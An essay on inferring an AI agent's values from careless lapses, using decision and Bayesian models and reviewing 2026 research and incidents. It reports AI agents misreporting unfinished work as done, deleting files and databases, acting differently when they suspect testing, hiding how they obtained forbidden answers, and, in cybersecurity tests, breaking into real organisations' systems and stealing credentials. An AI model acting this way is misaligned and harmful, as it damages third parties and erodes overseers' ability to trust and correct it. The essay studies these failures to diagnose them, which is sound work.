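It's easy to confuse two claims about the forgotten birthday. One is that the lapse expressed poor regard for the friend, which means that a lack of concern helped cause it. The other is that the lapse is evidence of poor regard, which means only that it makes poor regard more probable. The second claim is true if people with poor regard for their friends forget birthdays more often than people with proper regard do.

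A lapse can be evidence of an attitude that it doesn't express. A cough is evidence of pneumonia because people with pneumonia cough more than healthy people, even if dust caused this particular cough. Suppose a developer rewarded an AI agent for speed during training, which made it stop running optional commands and, separately, give less weight to other people's losses. The agent then skips the ownership check out of haste, not indifference. The skipped check is still evidence of indifference, because agents with this habit have usually had the training that also produces indifference.

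A lapse can also express indifference without being evidence of it. If the ownership command were so obscure that even the most considerate agents never used it, an indifferent agent might skip it because it didn't care, but its log would look the same as a considerate agent's.

Smith's account of responsibility depends on the claim about expression. She holds that we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgment in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask us to defend it, and it would make little sense to ask someone to defend an attitude that had nothing to do with what happened. For value diagnosis, the claim about evidence is enough. A researcher trying to estimate how likely it is that an agent gives other people too little weight can use any sign that is more common among agents that do. Some philosophers deny that an unwitting lapse expresses anything about a person's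 regard for others, but they could still accept that forgetful friends are, on average, a little less devoted.

It is also easier to interpret a lapse fairly when the interpretation doesn't decide whether someone is to blame. Bernecker discusses attributionism, the view that agents are responsible for whatever expresses their evaluative attitudes, and applies it to Alessandra, who left her dog in the hot van. He imagines that she loves the dog and had always looked after it well. An attributionist who wants to blame her must find some fault in her attitudes, and Bernecker worries that this will tempt us to misread her character. Someone interested only in her values can conclude that one lapse by a devoted owner shows very little about them.

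Our reactions to forgetful people don't measure their concern very well either. Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility for forgetting*, also found that people's judgments of responsibility did not depend on how much care the forgetful person had shown about what they forgot. Public anger at an AI agent might also not depend on how much the agent cared, in which case it would be a poor guide to the agent's values.

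### When a skipped check reveals low concern

A simple model helps to show when a skipped check is good evidence of low concern. Suppose the agent compares the likely harm to other people with the trouble of checking. Let p be the agent's own estimate of the chance that deleting the folder unchecked will destroy something another team needs. Let H be the size of that loss and k the cost of checking, measured on the same scale. Finally, let w be the weight the agent gives to losses that fall on others. If w is 1, the agent counts such a loss as fully as an equal loss to its own task, and if w is 0, it ignores the loss completely. The agent checks who owns the folder when

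p × w × H > k

If the agent skips the check, then p × w × H must have been at most k, so w is at most k / (p × H).

Suppose the other team would lose 1,000 units, the burden of checking is 5 units, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 0.02. The expected loss is then 20 units, four times the burden of checking, so an agent with full concern for the other team would have checked. This agent didn't, so its w is at most 5/20, or 0.25, which means it counts other people's losses at no more than a quarter of their full size.

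Now suppose the agent put the chance of harm at only 0.002. The expected loss falls to 2 units and the upper limit on w rises to 2.5. Even an agent with full concern would skip the check, because the burden of checking, 5 units, exceeds the expected loss. If the real chance was 0.02, the agent badly underestimated the danger, but this factual mistake is not evidence of bad values.

Mistakes about the other quantities have the same effect. An agent that believes its user hates delays might put the cost of checking at 25, which raises the limit on w to 1.25 even if it estimates the risk correctly. An agent that wrongly assumes the server has backups might put the loss at 100, which raises the limit to 2.5. We would need some reason to think the agent had made no such mistake before inferring low concern from the log.

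The model fits Arpaly's argument that the more concern a person would have needed to do the right thing, the less indifference they show by failing to do it. Being uncharitable takes much less indifference when one is grieving than when one is happy. In the model, grief makes it harder to act well. Bernecker says that we expect people to double and triple check if a life is at stake, which is a case where H is very large. The ownership check took a single command and protected a year's work, so an agent that knew both facts, took the risk seriously and still skipped the check would show very little concern.

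However, we would reach terrible conclusions if we used the real risk in place of the agent's own estimate. Diamond (2019), in *When a child dies of heatstroke*, reports that over the previous 20 years more than 400 children had suffered heatstroke because a driver forgot that they were in the car, and asks how loving and attentive parents can have such catastrophic lapses of memory. Glancing at the back seat takes almost no effort and the possible loss is enormous, so putting the real danger into the formula would imply that these parents hardly care about their children at all.

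Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, discusses a father who means to drop off his baby at a child-care center on the way to work. The drop-off isn't yet part of his routine and the baby sleeps quietly, so he drives his usual route while thinking about his lecture. Clarke calls such failures "executive rather than motivational", because the father wants the right thing but fails to carry it out. He cites the philosopher Santiago Amaya, who points out that a parent like this never prefers going straight to work. The father is no longer thinking of the danger, so in the model his p is effectively zero, and any value of w is compatible with what he did.

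The possibility of another owner played no part in the processing of the agent that deleted the measurements, so its p was also effectively zero, and the formula puts no limit on its w. As it stands, the model suits an agent that registered some risk and went ahead, which is often recklessness. For an unaware agent, we have to ask why the possibility never came up.

One way to extend the model is to treat an agent's attention as limited. Economists call this "rational inattention", and psychologists have a related idea called "resource rationality". An agent that can't consider everything does best to consider what usually matters most by its own standards. If it often cleans up shared servers, and the likely harm to others, weighted by w, usually outweighs the trouble of asking about owners, it would do well to ask out of habit. An agent without this habit might have a low w, or it might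 have habits that don't serve its values.

How much a careless act shows about an agent's values depends on how well the agent's habits fit those values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, are sceptical about using the idea to infer what people want, because they think it would be extremely difficult in practice and because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano warned against the corresponding assumption for AI, that an agent values whatever its training rewarded.

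### Comparing the explanations

Even careful agents sometimes slip, so a skipped check rarely proves that an agent's concern is below some limit. But it can make some explanations more probable than others. Suppose the researcher considers three explanations for the deletion: the agent gives other people due weight but slipped, it is indifferent to them, or it doesn't use ownership records because it can't understand them.

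Before learning of the deletion, the researcher gives due concern a probability of 0.60, indifference 0.15 and inability 0.25. The researcher expects an agent with due concern to skip the check one time in ten, and an indifferent or unable agent to skip it six times in ten. To update these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, we multiply each one by the chance of a skipped check under that explanation, which gives 0.06 for due concern, 0.09 for indifference and 0.15 for inability. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives updated probabilities of 0.20 for due concern, 0.30 for indifference and 0.50 for inability.

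The skipped check has doubled the probability of indifference, but inability is now the most probable explanation. To test for inability, the researcher shows the agent the folder's ownership record on its own and asks whose folder it is. The agent answers correctly. An agent with due concern or an indifferent one would do so with probability 0.95, but an agent that can't make sense of such records would do so with probability only 0.10. The same calculation now gives about 0.36 for due concern, 0.54 for indifference and 0.10 for inability.

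| | Due concern | Indifference | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chance of skipping the check | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability after the skipped check | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance of reading the record correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the correct reading | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Reading a record correctly counts against the agent because it nearly eliminates inability, which was the main innocent explanation. The probability that inability loses is shared between indifference and due concern. An agent with due concern is just as likely to read the record correctly as an indifferent one, so indifference remains one and a half times as probable as due concern, as it was before the test. To separate indifference from an honest slip, the researcher needs other experiments.

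This calculation doesn't involve blame. The researcher didn't have to decide whether the agent knew it was doing wrong, whether it had a fair chance to avoid the loss, or whether the other team's resentment would be justified. A volitionist who thinks the agent is blameless and a capacitarian who thinks it is guilty could both use these numbers and would get the same result, 0.54.

The calculation also shows why Levy's point about being busy matters. Suppose the agent was handling several urgent jobs at once, and that under this pressure even an agent with due concern would skip the check four times in ten. If the other numbers stay the same, the probabilities after a skipped check are 0.50 for due concern, 0.19 for indifference and 0.31 for inability. The probability of indifference has risen only slightly from its initial 0.15.

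What we believed about an agent before the lapse matters just as much. *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, by Irving, Murray and colleagues, describes a dispute about why information about someone's character affects how much we blame them. Some researchers think character is a basic factor in blame, while others think it is only evidence about the mental states and processes behind the act. In value diagnosis, we can use what we know of an agent's character to set the starting probabilities. Suppose that only one parent in a thousand is indifferent to their child, and that an indifferent parent is ten times as likely to leave the child in the car. About 99 in every 100 parents who make this mistake would still care about their child. We know much less about a newly released AI model, so we can't dismiss its lapses as confidently.

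All these figures are invented, and a real case would be messier. Arpaly's dusty floor suggests that an agent could be both indifferent and unable, which would need another column in the table. We could fairly easily measure how often a particular model reads ownership records correctly. Finding out how often an agent with due concern skips the check would be much harder, because we would first have to identify such agents, presumably by looking at how they behave.

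### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

We can't escape this circle just by watching more behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function scores every possible action in every situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner turns the reward function into behavior, and contains all the agent's intelligence, mistakes and biases. We see only the behavior and have to infer both parts from it.

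Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with the agent's behavior. This is because any reward function can be combined with a planner that produces exactly that behavior no matter what the agent wants. An agent that deletes another team's data might therefore value other people's data but be bad at protecting it, or it might competently pursue its own task and care about nothing else. It might even wish the other team well but always act against its wishes.

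Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, even though most of us would dismiss the last agent as absurd and look for a simpler explanation. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave as it does. Another is that whatever the agent does is exactly what it wants to do. They also show that if we reverse both parts of an explanation, so that the agent has the opposite values and always acts against them, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that cares about us from one that wants to harm us but always does the opposite.

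These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on mostly informal arguments, that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the useless ones. The basic problem doesn't depend on that conjecture, because the reversed explanation is a serious rival even if the useless ones are not.

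People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone, but they don't conclude that we can never know what anyone wants. The researcher's calculation includes such assumptions, most obviously that an indifferent agent skips the check more often than an agent with due concern. Someone who assumed the reverse would take the same log as evidence that the agent cared.

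The assumptions we use to judge people may not suit AI agents. These assumptions vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another. When a colleague ignores an obvious warning, we suspect they didn't care, because we know roughly what a competent adult finds easy. But a model may write excellent code and still miss a warning that any office worker would notice.

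A common assumption is that agents are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose the better option and make random mistakes, with serious mistakes being rarer. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a quirk in how an agent writes summaries makes it lose warnings whenever it summarises a long job. An observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that the agent doesn't care about warnings. Owain Evans and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by inferring particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. That can work if the agent's real bias is among those the researchers thought to include.

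Researchers studying an AI agent may know how its developer trained it, and they can sometimes examine its internal processing as well as its behavior. This evidence can rule out some of the stranger planners. For example, if researchers found that the agent represented another team's loss and that this representation made deletion less likely, they would have little reason to think that the agent wished the team harm but acted against that wish. They would still need to assume which internal states count as giving weight to people.

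### Repeated lapses

We normally take repeated lapses more seriously than a single one. Bernecker considers a man who has often forgotten his partner's birthday more blameworthy than one who forgets it for the first time, because the repeat offender could have known about his tendency and set up reminders. Repetition matters for value diagnosis because habitual forgetting is less likely to be an accident. If the agent in the numerical example skips the check again before the researcher tests it, the probability of due concern falls from 0.20 to 0.04, while indifference rises to 0.36 and inability to 0.60. The second skipped check doesn't help us choose between indifference and inability, since it is equally likely under both.

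This calculation assumes that, under each explanation, a skipped check on one occasion doesn't make another more likely. That may be false if the researcher runs the same task again. Perhaps an agent with due concern skips the check one time in ten because one task in ten is misleading, for instance when someone has named an important folder "temp". Such an agent would skip the check every time it met that folder. If the lapses of indifferent and unable agents also depended entirely on the task, repeating the same task a hundred times would leave the probabilities at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The researcher would learn more from a variety of tasks.

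AI agents raise a further problem, because many of them can be copies of one model. If a dozen engineers who trained at different schools all skip the same check, we might suspect something they share, such as pressure from their employer. A dozen copies of one model share nearly everything, including every quirk the model picked up in training, so we can learn a lot about the model from their lapses. If copies skip the check in 30 out of 100 runs, we can be fairly confident that the model's long-run rate on that task is between 20 and 40 per cent. This estimate measures the model's disposition, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to let another copy work on the backup server.

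The same hundred runs are much weaker evidence about why the model became careless. Suppose the developer suspects that rewarding speed caused it. If the cause was instead an accident of this particular training run, every copy of the model would be just as careless. The thirty lapses fit both explanations, and so would any further lapses by the same model.

To find out whether rewarding speed was responsible, the developer would have to train several models with that reward and several without it, then compare how often they skip the check. This costs far more than rerunning one model. Even then, if the models share much of their training data, a blind spot found in all of them could come from the data rather than the reward.

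## Telling lack of concern from lack of ability

In the calculation, the researcher compared three explanations for the deleted folder. Two more are possible, since an agent may also lack information or may have learned in training to look successful. The five explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent never had the relevant fact, or had lost it by the time it acted | Lapses stop when the fact appears just before the act |
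| Inability | The agent had the fact but could not work out what followed from it | Lapses persist even when the agent's own task would suffer |
| Random error | The agent usually takes care, and this run went differently | Lapses are rare, and no commoner when other people bear the loss |
| Habit of seeming to succeed | Training rewarded work that looked finished | Lapses gather in the steps that nobody is likely to check |
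| Indifference | The agent gives other people's losses little weight | Lapses are commoner when other people bear the loss |

Several of these can be true at once. The last two are especially easy to confuse, because either would make an agent protect its own results more carefully than another team's data. But an agent that only wants to seem successful will also cut corners on its user's work wherever no one would notice, while an agent that is indifferent only to outsiders will do that work properly.

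The most charitable explanation for an agent's mistake, that it lacked information, is often wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of AI agents and found that in 68 of them, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Those 19 runs look more like recklessness than negligence, because the agent stated the problem. The 41 runs in which agents never mentioned the evidence are harder to classify, because an agent may notice something without writing it down.

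*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an audit of 100 failures by twelve models. In 72, the main fault was mishandling evidence about what the task required. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem, then made no edit in response across four submissions. In another five, it never ran the test that would have settled the question. Small open models mostly failed before reaching that point, so their scores measure a lack of basic ability rather than their priorities.

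It helps to ask whether the agent looked at the evidence at all. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) examines agents that answer questions by searching documents, and separates those that answered without properly inspecting the evidence from those that read at least some of the right passages and still got the answer wrong. The agent that deleted the measurements never opened the ownership record, so it can't have misread it. This doesn't explain why it didn't look, and the study deliberately labels only observable behavior, not what a model intended.

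### Failures of ability and failures of aim

The writer Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that we are often wrong to suspect inability when an agent does something stupid. Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera shows. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one, and the child was wearing a hat. Better aim would make the drone safer if its problem were poor aim, but deadlier if it had learned to target people in hats.

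Brennan sees the same thing in several familiar faults of language models. A model that invents an answer could have written "I don't know", but its training rewarded correct guesses and gave no reward for admitting ignorance. A model that flatters its user could have disagreed, but people rated flattering answers higher. A coding agent that deletes important files could also have left them alone.

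The point about files is weaker than it looks, because any agent can leave a folder alone, but recognising which folders to leave alone is difficult. Brennan concedes that an agent sincerely trying to help may not understand that its user wants to keep certain files. A reader of the essay also asked why an ordinary software bug wouldn't count as misalignment on this approach.

Having the wrong aim is also different from lacking concern. The drone might give full weight to civilians' lives but treat a hat as the sign of a soldier. It would be very dangerous, but not because of indifference, and better training data about hats might fix it. Brennan gives good reason not to assume that an agent failed because it couldn't succeed, but we would need more evidence to conclude that it didn't care.

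### What scattered failures show

If the same agent checks the folder's owner on some runs and not on others, it's tempting to put the lapses down to random error. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is scattered in this way. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

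error = bias² + variance

Bias is high when a model keeps making the same mistake, and variance is high when its answers differ from run to run. The team calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always fails the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and well behind today's best. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repaired real software. The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

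In all of these settings, failures became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their failures were at least as scattered, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and left bias unchanged.

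Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down.

Error-incoherence, though, measures the pattern of failures, not their cause. Suppose we score each run of the disk-space task as 0 if the agent checks the owner and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent skips the check in a fraction q of runs, its average squared error is q, its bias² is q², and its variance is q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q. An agent that skips the check in 5% of runs scores 0.95, and one that skips it in 60% scores 0.40. For a single yes-or-no choice, the measure only restates the failure rate. It is more informative across many tasks, where it can distinguish an agent that always fails at half of them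 from one that fails at every task half the time.

Weak concern can produce scattered failures too. In the model from the previous section, an agent checks when p × w × H is greater than k. Suppose the possible loss (H) is still 1,000 units and the cost of checking (k) is still 5, and the agent's estimate of the risk (p) varies uniformly at random between 0 and 0.04 from run to run. An agent with full concern (w = 1) skips the check when its estimate is below 0.005, which happens in one run out of eight. An agent that counts other people's losses at a quarter of their size (w = 0.25) skips it when its estimate is below 0.02, which happens in half its runs. Both agents fail at random, but three-quarters of the less concerned agent's lapses would not have happened with full concern.

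RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a high share of variance in a model's error is no reassurance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, but we couldn't rule out that it would pursue goals we would hate. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of propensity. That distinction is crucial for judging carelessness, but the measure doesn't capture it, because a model that always misreads ownership records has the same bias as one that always ignores them.

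In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They revised the post but defended the paper. They argued that if a model pursues bad goals, we are better off if those goals change from run to run. This seems right for an AI that might pursue a harmful goal over a long time. It is less reassuring for people on a shared server, who can lose their data just as easily to carelessness that varies from run to run.

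Two other critics offered different explanations of the main finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers seem plausible than a short one, so the effect of length might come from the questions and not from the models. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that "incoherence" covers agents that lost track of important information, agents that never looked for it, and agents that considered it but gave it the wrong weight. Its author expects lost information to explain most of the scatter in long tasks but presents no experiment to confirm this.

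### Work that only looks finished

Some of the most detailed evidence that AI agents have a habit of seeming to succeed comes from people who use them heavily. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He often gave the models large, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, and he thinks this made the problems he saw more common than in typical use.

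On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Greenblatt once asked it to convert a program to a different method of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model reported that the leftover functions were there to preserve compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. On another occasion, a script for setting up new machines failed with error messages, and the model reported that the task was done.

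Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete. He thinks this was mostly because it could work with more text at once. But he saw it cheat more often, perhaps because he had started giving it harder tasks.

Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of learned habits, something like subconscious drives, rather than a secret plan. He mainly blames training on tasks where graders couldn't easily tell good work from work that looked good. Inability could explain why the models failed at the hard parts of a task, but not why they hid the failures in their reports. He allows that some of his other examples, such as models overlooking obvious flaws in a dataset until he asked about them, may be partly problems of ability.

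The models' quick admissions show that they could recognise what they had left out, but not that they did so while writing their reports. The question may have prompted the thought, as with the surgeon. Greenblatt is also unsure how available the knowledge was at the time. When he asked Opus 4.5 why it had invented time constraints, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He thinks its insight into itself is probably too limited for this answer to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

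Readers who replied to the essay mostly disagreed about what the observations meant. One, who works at an AI company, emphasised that current models don't scheme against their overseers or strategically cover up their mistakes, and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed about scheming and admissions but was less certain about cover-ups. Another reader thought Greenblatt had been too generous, because models trying to earn whatever training rewarded would behave this way even without subconscious drives. Others thought many of the problems lay on the border between alignment and ability, or compared the models to employees who exaggerate their work to win promotion.

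Whether the habit is deliberate matters less for value diagnosis than for blame. A model that gives more weight to looking successful than to succeeding has bad priorities in the functional sense, even if nothing in its processing resembles a decision to deceive. But it isn't necessarily indifferent to outsiders, since the main victim is often its own user.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these behaviors would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks just as close to the limits of the models available then, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. They had not disappeared by July. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which Claude Code told a user that it had gone through 80 files when it had opened only 11. Several developers complained that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6,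 deleted files without being told to, and one of them lost a production database. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Nolan that such "laziness" comes from models taking the easiest path despite the rules. The cause can be more mundane, though. An audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April concluded that the tool had become lazy, and Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. These reports are anecdotes, so they are weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

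### Reading the reasoning and asking afterwards

Seven tests can help us choose between the five explanations. Reading a model's reasoning and questioning the model afterwards mainly test its awareness. Showing it the evidence alone tests its ability. Changing who would suffer and offering the model a way to stop that has no downside mainly test its concern. Rerunning the model with edited evidence and reading its internal activity can test both awareness and concern.

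The easiest test is to read what the model wrote before it acted. If it mentioned the risk, it was very probably aware of it. But the reasons it gives for going ahead may be misleading, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They taught copies of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded both the copies and the original model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end, the copies answered such requests nearly as often as the original. But before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

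The original and the rule-trained copies had all learned the same behavior from the same reward, but someone reading these transcripts might conclude that the copies had misjudged the facts and that the original didn't care. A model can learn to write excuses as a way around a rule, so we shouldn't treat an excuse as proof of an honest mistake.

Transcripts are still a good source of ideas to test. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop on websites, researchers read and labelled 200 transcripts to find recurring faults. They then tested each fault in a separate experiment that held the agent's decision problem fixed, rather than relying on how often it appeared in the transcripts.

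Asking the agent afterwards is almost as easy, but it needs a control, such as giving the transcript to another model and asking it the same question. If the other model spots the missing check just as readily, the agent's confession is weak evidence of what it was aware of when it acted. The wording also matters, because "Did you check who owned the folder?" gives the answer away. The researcher can instead ask "How did you decide which folder to delete?" and see whether the agent brings up ownership itself.

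### Changing the situation

The researcher calculated that inability was a much less likely explanation after showing the agent the ownership record by itself. But an agent that can read such a record may still be unable to tell when to look for one. In a harder version of the test, the researcher would describe the shared server and ask the agent what it would want to know before deleting anything.

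We can test concern by keeping the task the same and changing who would bear the loss. *CAVEAT* also changed one feature at a time, for example by moving a product into a sponsored slot to see whether agents stopped searching too soon. Here, the folder could hold either files the agent needs for its own task or another team's measurements, with equally clear signs of ownership. Suppose the agent checks in 95 runs out of 100 when its own files are at risk but in only 40 when the other team's measurements are. Inability can't explain the difference, because both cases require the same check. If it checks in 40 runs either way, it is probably careless in general rather than especially unconcerned about others.

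The researcher could then repeat both versions with a notice that someone will review the log. If the agent checks much more often with the notice, regardless of who owns the data, it is probably responding to how its work will look.

An agent may also behave better because it suspects a test, in which case its test results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's safety testing. Readings of the model's internal activity and its own words suggested awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in behavioral audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions.

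Rerunning the agent from a recorded point lets us change what it knows without changing anything else. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a transcript isn't enough to show that something in an agent's history caused its failure. They recommend freezing the run partway through, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. They also recommend measuring whether the restored run matches the original, because the restart itself might change the agent's behavior. In one check, restoring the exact position in the random number sequence made all 24 cases match the live run.

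If the agent's summary had dropped the notice about contacting owners, the researcher could restore it just before the deletion. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes this test and concludes that if the agent then behaves well, its values were fine and it had only lost the information. That doesn't follow, because the notice reminds the agent of a rule as well as supplying a fact, and an indifferent agent may obey a rule it has just read.

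Changing what the record says about the folder would be more informative. In one version, the folder holds the only copy of the measurements, and in another, the team has a backup. If the agent writes that this is the only copy but deletes it as often as when there is a backup, it was aware of the loss and apparently gave it no weight. If it never mentions that this is the only copy but deletes less often when there is no backup, the fact probably influenced its choice.

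Anthropic has also used resampling to compare models. It cut coding transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had each model choose the next action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18–25% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 40–48% of the time. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts. Even at points where a model had originally done something destructive, most reruns did not. This suggests that chance plays a large part in such actions, but the example of the less concerned agent shows that weak concern could also play a part.

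Agents sometimes continue because stopping would mean failing the task. To remove that pressure, the researcher could add a button that refers the folder to its owner, and count the task as complete if the agent presses it. In the model of the skipped check, this brings k close to zero, so any agent that recognises a real risk to others and gives it some weight should press the button. Deleting the folder after recognising the risk is therefore strong evidence of indifference. Pressing the button shows less, because the agent may take the button's presence as a hint that there is something to ask about. An agent that learned in training to treat questions as failures may also expect pressing the button to count against it.

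A test of this kind should also penalise needless stopping, or a model could pass by giving up on everything. Anthropic penalised such stopping in a test on a simulated production system, but under harsher conditions, with time pressure and no human to consult. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for instance because it gave up without looking for a safe solution. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* compares the total of 0.8% with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

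These figures measure conduct, not states of mind. Anthropic says it uses "reckless" loosely, to mean ignoring common-sense or explicit safety limits, and doesn't generally mean to imply anything about how the model assessed the risk. An action it calls reckless could therefore be negligence in the sense used here.

### Reading internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can look for patterns in them, called features, that correspond to concepts such as security risk. These features can provide evidence of awareness that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

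Anthropic examined a session in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model began inspecting the program, and grew stronger as the model searched the memory. Anthropic concluded that the model was somewhat aware that its actions might be unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. A volitionist would say this difference settles whether the model is to blame.

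In another session, a model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and the model submitted the answer without revealing how it had found it. From the written record alone, it would have been much harder to tell when the model began knowingly doing wrong.

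A feature's label is only an interpretation, and Anthropic warns that its tool for translating activations into sentences can produce made-up details. An active "security risk" feature may also mean only that the model recognised the topic. To find out whether the risk affected the model's choice, researchers have to strengthen or weaken the feature and see what the model does, a technique called steering.

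When Anthropic moderately strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched for credentials less and often refused to continue. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model also searched less, apparently because it no longer generated the idea. The feature seems to have represented both the method and something bad about it. This suggests that the model had some concern, but too little to stop it, though in some other settings moderate strengthening made the bad behavior more common.

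Steering also pointed to too little deliberation as a cause, distinct from plain indifference or inability. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with caution or perfectionism did the opposite, and deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely. A model like this might give other people's losses enough weight when it stops to think about them, but not stop often enough. Requiring it to pause before every deletion might then help more than teaching it again that other people's data matters.

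## How Claude's attacks on real systems in 2026 were diagnosed

During security tests in 2026, four models from Anthropic's Claude family attacked real organisations' computer systems. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which an outside company had built, left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

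Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security firms' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded its users' records, and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into a third party's machine. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a momentary slip can't explain them.

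### From false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It thought the models had believed, falsely but arguably reasonably, that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. This attributes the lapse to a lack of information, the most charitable of the five explanations. But Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths, whatever the model believed.

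A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the setup, but it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

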